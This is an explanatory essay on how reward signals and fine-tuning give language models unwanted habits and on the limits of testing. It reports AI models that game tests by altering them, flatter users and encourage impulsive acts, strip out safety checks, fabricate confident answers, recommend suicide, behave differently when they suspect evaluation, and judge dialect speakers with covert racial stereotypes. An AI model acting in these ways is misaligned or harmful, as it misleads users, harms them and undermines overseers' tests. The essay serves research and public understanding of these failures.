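On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which may have posed risks to users' mental health.

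OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, for example, and others whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

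In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the shift. Some invented numbers show how suddenly the balance can tip. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user ratings add 2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.4 points. At 60%, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage it. Two changes that each cut the primary signal's weight by ten percentage points would pass separate tests, because at 70% flattery still lowers the score by 0.1 points.

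Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

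OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The numbers also partly depended on what the model had been trained to do. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well on that measure whether or not its answers had become more useful.

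The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Neither measure involved retraining. The rollback was a shut-down control, and it worked because OpenAI still had the older version.

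In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

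Better annotators might not have prevented sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models both sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Another study it covers tested 11 models on moral conflicts, and in 48% of cases the models sided with whichever party the user claimed to be. A comparison of 17 models found that alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it.

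### OpenAI's goblins

Another habit is easier to study because it was harmless. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked it to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

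Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

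The instructions explained only part of this, because mentions had also grown from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody had decided to reward goblins, but playful metaphors were a good sign of a playful style, and the model apparently put goblins in many of them.

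OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But when it tracked mentions of goblins during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The formula for the RLHF optimum would not predict this, since goblins earn no extra reward under other instructions. In a real model, however, all answers depend on the same parameters, so rewarding goblins under one set of instructions can also make them more common under others.

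Reusing the model's answers made the problem worse. Developers often include model-written answers in the examples for later supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made goblins more common in answers, they also became more common in these examples, and training on them made the next model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

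OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that had favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

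OpenAI had unusual advantages in this investigation because it could search for a single word and had access to every reward and training example. Even so, about four months passed between the first count and the personality's retirement. Many habits are harder to count. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and warns that frequency alone does not identify one, because people also use some expressions often for good reasons. A keyword search cannot find a tendency to agree with users or to give women more cautious career advice.

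Filtering the training data may also work less well for such habits. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on records of AI agents at work. Another model had written these records under instructions to include harmful actions. The fine-tuned models still picked up a tendency to misbehave after the harmful actions were removed from the records. The researchers suspect that this tendency is spread through the remaining data, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of steps, but they have not established how.

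### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Behaviour trained in one context can spread to others, sometimes in disturbing ways. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They created 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had a model write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts, counting a response as misaligned if it showed an intention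 to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss it.

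Training on rewards can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though a reward is just a number and contains far less information than a written example. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy". The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, whereas safety training had made no meaningful difference in the experiments with written examples.

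The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. Ten of the 2.1 million features it separated strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important was active in text by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Someone who gives bad medical advice on purpose is likely to be bad in other ways, so strengthening that character is an easy way for a model to fit the new examples.

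In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that fine-tuning brings out characters the model had already learned.

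*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of misalignment as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some questions maliciously and others normally. Most of the experiments also use artificial data with deliberately wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed answers written by real people, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned, not counting versions of the model that had become incoherent.

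The researchers also found a case that nobody had set up. For internal tests, OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, including dangerous ones, using a reward model that favoured compliance. When users asked this version harmless questions about problems in their lives, it sometimes recommended suicide. The training was meant to stop refusals, but it apparently also taught the model to volunteer harmful advice. OpenAI had not known about this behaviour before the study.

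### Cheating on tests

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. Much reinforcement learning now uses programming tasks, in which the model earns a reward if its code passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes get the reward by changing the tests. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family trained with a grader that could not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A comparison model, trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, almost never tried to cheat. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 written examples of such cheating. None of these models gave a misaligned answer to any of the 44 prompts.

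Other tests did find a difference. The cheating models were more likely to state an answer confidently when the question required a tool they did not have. They were also more likely to remove a program's safety checks when given a task such as making it more efficient. The fine-tuned GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training. Someone who relied only on the main misalignment test would have concluded that learning to cheat had done no wider harm. But the toxic persona feature was more active in the fine-tuned GPT-4o, so examining the model's internals could have given a warning.

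Reward hacking on one task can also lead to sycophancy. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), the sycophancy rate of a model trained only to exploit coding tests rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two behaviours look different, but in both the model learns to satisfy whoever is giving the score.

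Researchers at Anthropic showed in November 2025 that reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks where a model learns it. When they then gave the model ordinary feedback training on chat, its behaviour improved in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model acts through software tools. This gap is plausible, since annotators who compare chat answers never see what the model does with a file system or an email account. The experiments in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* point to a similar gap in testing. All the fine-tuned models declined by similar amounts on general tests of safety and bias, but they differed clearly in how they misbehaved as agents, so the general scores could not have identified the worst ones.

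### What training can repair once the cause is known

A small amount of further training can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning it instead on 120 correct answers about health reduced the rate to 0.5%. The model trained on health answers still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so correct examples from an unrelated field mainly stopped the misalignment from spreading beyond code. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning rather than feedback training.

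A model that tests well after such a repair may still have the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models trained on insecure code that was presented as material for a class, a framing that had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained this way behaved almost perfectly on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers to some questions when they came with a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o showed no comparable increase in misaligned answers.

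Developers can also correct these behaviours by changing RLHF itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* proposes adding comparisons to the preference data in which the answer with the unwanted feature is marked as worse. A reward model trained on them is less likely to reward that feature. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) changes the training objective so that the model cannot become more likely to agree with the user than it was before. Of the models that meet this condition, the method selects the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the model would otherwise learn from the feedback. OpenAI made a simpler change of this kind when it removed the reward for goblins.

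All these methods require someone to identify the habit first. A developer cannot mark a flattering answer as worse without knowing that flattery is the problem, and general examples of good behaviour may not help. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that training on well-behaved examples can cause bad behaviour, because an answer that is right in one context may be wrong in another. The researchers demonstrated this for gender equality, privacy and physical safety. General alignment tests missed the resulting problems, and adding general alignment data did not reduce them effectively. Adding data on the affected subject was effective, as was including a few relevant examples in the prompt. The researchers conclude that inspecting the training data is not enough to predict how a model will behave, and that developers need to test the model thoroughly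 after training.

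## Can training and testing rule out rare bad answers?

A developer who tests a finished model samples a few thousand of the billions of answers it will give. If none of them are bad, what the developer can conclude depends on why answers vary and how closely the test prompts resemble real ones.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Some variation in a model's answers comes from the random draw of each token, which developers adjust with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a model continuing "The capital of Australia is" might have three candidates, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a temperature of 1.

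| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes "Melbourne" about 80 times rarer. At zero the formula no longer works, so the software takes the most likely token. That removes both wrong answers here, but if the model had given "Sydney" a 60% probability, it would answer "Sydney" every time. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, whether or not they are true.

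Commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The main cause, according to the company Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison 2025), is that the load on the server varies. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up numbers, which matters because computers round. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from the left, because 1,004 is rounded down each time, but to 1,010 when the two fours are added first. The differences inside a model are far smaller, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Making the calculations independent of batch size made all 1,000 outputs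 match, but added about 34% overhead.

A model that always answers a question the same way can still fail when a user words it differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such changes with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four versions that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers sampled six answers to each question and calculated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

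Most of the leading models' errors are repeatable. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it always gets the same 97% of questions right and the others wrong, only the four versions matter and the figure is about 89% (0.97⁴). The leading models are much closer to the second figure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.9% when one success in four tries was enough, so asking again would hardly ever have helped. Chance plays a larger part in weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, scored 68.7% on one try and 83.6% with four.

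Kelly and colleagues found only a weak connection between a model failing one question and failing similar ones, which makes repeatable errors harder to find. In most question families where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions in a combined 11 of 324. A tester who tried only those three would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

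These failure rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a mid-2026 panel had got wrong. Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models did better on question families that contained only text. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly. Safety measures also made some models less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or was blocked by its provider's filters in 1.6% of its attempts, although every question was harmless.

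### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For any large number N of tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/N.

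If the model then gives 100 million comparable answers, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. A model that fails once in 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about 1,000 times in 100 million answers. Lowering the upper bound to one expected failure in 100 million answers would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

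The tests also have to be independent. A developer could reach 10,000 tests by running 100 prompts 100 times each. This would check random variation thoroughly, but for errors that depend on the prompt it is a sample of only 100, and the bound is 3 in 100. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that in the best models, prompt-dependent errors are more common than random ones.

The main difficulty is that the calculation assumes users' prompts are comparable to the test prompts, as if both were random samples from the same population. Suppose 1% of real prompts are of a kind the tests never included, such as very long conversations in a language none of the testers speak, and the model fails on 5% of them. These prompts alone would produce 50,000 failures in 100 million answers, more than the bound seemed to allow. Running a thousand times as many tests of the old kind would not remove any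 of these failures.

Developers can reduce this gap by testing on real conversations, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. But past conversations can't include uses that people will think of only after a new model makes them possible. Tests also detect only what somebody has decided to measure. GPT-4o passed its launch tests in April 2025 because none measured sycophancy.

A model may also behave differently in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Its good behaviour there is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

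### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Besides checking whether one answer to a prompt is acceptable, testers can measure how likely an answer to it is to show a particular unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. Prompts with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is 10,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a specific harmful text, the researchers can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the text to appear.

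Their forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n, the theory suggests that −log Q(n) shrinks in proportion to a power of n, and many of the measured tails roughly followed this pattern. Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved as n grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A developer who has never seen a failure can therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include about one that fails one time in ten. To make a forecast, the researchers plot −log(−log p) against log n for the ten highest elicitation probabilities p and fit a straight line.

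They tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, including some with only 100 test requests, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

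The forecasts also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary roles, such as medical or sales assistants, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power. They predicted the highest probability of the bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. How a model chooses between two options may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can write anything.

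Prompts that each rarely produce a bad answer can together pose a serious risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 86%. The researchers found the same effect in their data, where the overall risk was high even where no request regularly produced harmful text.

The researchers tested the method on forecasts covering up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the original test. Going from thousands of test prompts to billions of real ones means extrapolating further, and because each forecast depends on ten values, an unusual sample can distort it. The experiments also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they don't solve the problem of untested situations. Attackers make that problem worse by changing their prompts in response to the model. As Jones and colleagues suggest, developers could reduce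 these problems by measuring elicitation probabilities after launch, on the prompts that people actually send, and intervening when the highest ones approach a dangerous level.

Measuring very small probabilities takes a great many samples when a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method that uses the model's internal activations to steer sampling towards rare outcomes, and suggests that its estimates could be used in forecasts of this kind.

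### What RLHF does to the spread of answers

Some of the models in these experiments were trained to refuse dangerous requests. Jones and colleagues found that a request that usually led to a refusal could still produce useful instructions if they sampled enough answers. This is to be expected, since RLHF can affect common answers strongly and rare ones much less.

A starting model might answer a question in five acceptable ways, each 20% of the time. If the reward model scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and β = 0.1, the model at the RLHF optimum uses the highest-scoring way 64% of the time and the lowest-scoring about 1%. Its answers become much more uniform, even though each 0.1 step in score corresponds to a preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%.

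Suppose that a bad answer to prompts of this kind has a probability of one in a million. If training samples and scores 100,000 answers to them, there is a 90% chance that the bad one never comes up, so the reward model never penalises it. Training on other answers could still make it rarer or, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, more common. Even a bad answer that the reward model scores correctly keeps some probability, such as the 1 in 2,700 calculated earlier for the RLHF optimum.

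A developer who compares a model before and after RLHF will see more consistent answers and fewer bad ones. Both improvements are real, but neither is a reliable guide to the rarest failures. If the developer finds 20 bad answers in 1,000 before training and none in 1,000 afterwards, they have shown only that the rate fell from about 2% to somewhere below 0.3%.

### Confident falsehoods

More uniform answers are a disadvantage when they are hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. It also argues that fine-tuning often concentrates probability on fewer answers, which makes a model appear more certain than it should.

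*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) places much of the blame for hallucinations on the way developers grade answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. The researchers reviewed the evaluations used in popular leaderboards and found only one that gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Automatic graders can make the problem worse because they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

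Deducting points for wrong answers changes when a model should guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and not answering scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is 1 point, or more than 75% when it is 3 points. Developers could use this rule in training as well as in tests, but it works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right.

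AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as correct ones gets zero. Only four of 40 models scored above zero in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

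The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such large differences between models of the same generation mean that a high rate of guessing is avoidable. However, the rate does not fall automatically as models improve. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%, higher than its predecessor's.

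A model with a low guessing rate doesn't necessarily know more. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 and guessing rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and, by the same calculation, about 5% wrong. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Opus because it is right more often. The share of a model's answers that are false matters more to someone who can't check them, and that share is about one in five for Opus and one in 14 for Carbon.

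People sometimes check a chatbot by asking the same question twice. This can expose an invented answer if it changes, but not if the model repeats it. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, but it still guesses on more than half of the factual questions it can't answer correctly.

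## Does RLHF remove stereotypes or hide them?

Feedback training can miss a stereotype even if it affects thousands of answers. Whether it does depends largely on how openly the stereotype appears. A stereotype is overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names a social group, such as a request to describe African Americans, and covert when the prompt only implies the group, perhaps through a dialect. Several research teams have found that models trained with human feedback show little overt stereotyping but a good deal of covert stereotyping.

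### Judging speakers by their dialect

The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which volunteers listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. The researchers instead gave language models tweets, some in African American English (AAE) and some in Standard American English. In the stricter version of the test, each of 2,019 AAE tweets had a translation into standard English. For example, the translation of a tweet beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" began "I am so happy". The other version used unrelated tweets, since speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things. Both versions gave similar results.

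The researchers put each tweet into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. They compared the two dialects by taking the log of the ratio of each adjective's probabilities. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after a tweet in AAE and 0.2% after its translation, the result is log(0.3 / 0.2), or about 0.41. An average near zero over all the tweets would mean that dialect makes no difference.

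The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933 in which Americans picked words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that three older model families (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5) associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. People also chose some favourable words, such as "musical" and "religious", but the models' other top adjectives were also insults, such as "dirty" and "rude". On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the models' associations with AAE were more negative than the views people expressed in any of the studies.

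Dialect also affected the models' decisions. Hofmann and colleagues had them match 84 occupations to people based on their tweets. The models linked African American English (AAE) least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAE users to death, compared with 22.8% of standard English users.

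Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could account for the results. They checked this with texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts full of errors. Each of eight typical features of AAE, such as "finna" for something about to happen, evoked the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

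### What changed with human feedback

When Hofmann and colleagues asked models directly about African Americans, most of the models gave favorable answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, gave only positive words, such as "brilliant". To see what effect the feedback had, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was trained without it.

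| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability when the prompt names the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability when only the dialect implies it | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of stereotype when the prompt names the group | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength of stereotype when only the dialect implies it | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The overt stereotypes became significantly weaker and more favourable. The covert stereotypes did not change significantly in strength or favourability. Each average comes from only nine prompts, so the researchers could have missed a small covert improvement. However, the spread of their results makes it unlikely that covert favourability improved by more than about 0.55 points, compared with 0.83 for overt favourability. Model size had a similarly uneven effect. Larger models were better at processing AAE and less prejudiced when a prompt named African Americans, but more prejudiced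 when dialect was the only cue to the speaker's race.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training hides racism on the surface but leaves it in place underneath. They also regard covert stereotypes as a fundamentally different kind of bias from overt ones. If that is right, their results can be described equally well as training reducing the overt bias and not affecting the covert one. People who ask a chatbot about African Americans do get less prejudiced answers, but developers are misled if they test only for overt prejudice and take a good result as proof that the model has none.

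GPT-3.5 is a later model, not GPT-3 with feedback added, so other differences between the two may have contributed to the results. All 12 models in the study are also old by now. The newest was the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Tests on newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, in opposed pairs such as politeness and rudeness. All three rated the standard English versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The researchers measured each gap as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The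 gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness, but below 0.2 for determination.

Most gaps grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together. DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%. Ranking job applicants involves this kind of comparison, so a test that presents one text at a time may underestimate bias in such tasks.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This reduced bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated tweets one at a time, but increased it in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model when they rated tweets side by side. The researchers see this as evidence that safety training has not dealt with overt bias. But Hofmann and colleagues tested overt bias differently, by asking about African Americans as a group. A model may have learned to speak well of African Americans without learning that the dialect label refers to the same people.

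*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.5, but on reasoning questions rather than stereotypes. Every model family did worse when the questions were in African American English (AAE). In nine smaller open models, AAE reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, whereas random typing errors and translation into other languages reduced it by at most 1.2. This disadvantage begins before any feedback training. The loss of nine base models was 0.56 higher on AAE than on the same questions in standard English, so a typical token of AAE received little more than half the probability of a typical token in standard English.

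### A word-association test

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for covert stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They based their method on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People tend to be quicker when the categories fit a stereotype, even if they reject that stereotype when asked.

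Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with choices. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and had it write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. For school subjects, the score is

(humanities labelled "girl" / all subjects labelled "girl") + (sciences labelled "boy" / all subjects labelled "boy") − 1.

In a typical response, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1, one that always reversed it would score −1, and one that split the labels evenly would score 0.

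In early 2024 the researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes with 33,600 different prompts. They found significant bias on 19 of the 21, all except the tests with Asian and Hispanic names. Racial bias was the strongest. In one response GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which is the maximum bias score. Larger models tended to score higher.

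GPT-4 had looked almost free of bias on standard tests. One of them, BBQ, includes questions about people that can't be answered from the information given, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of these questions.

### Why feedback training might miss covert stereotypes

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers are removing overt racism because people generally know it exists, while covert racism gets much less attention. Common datasets for feedback training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

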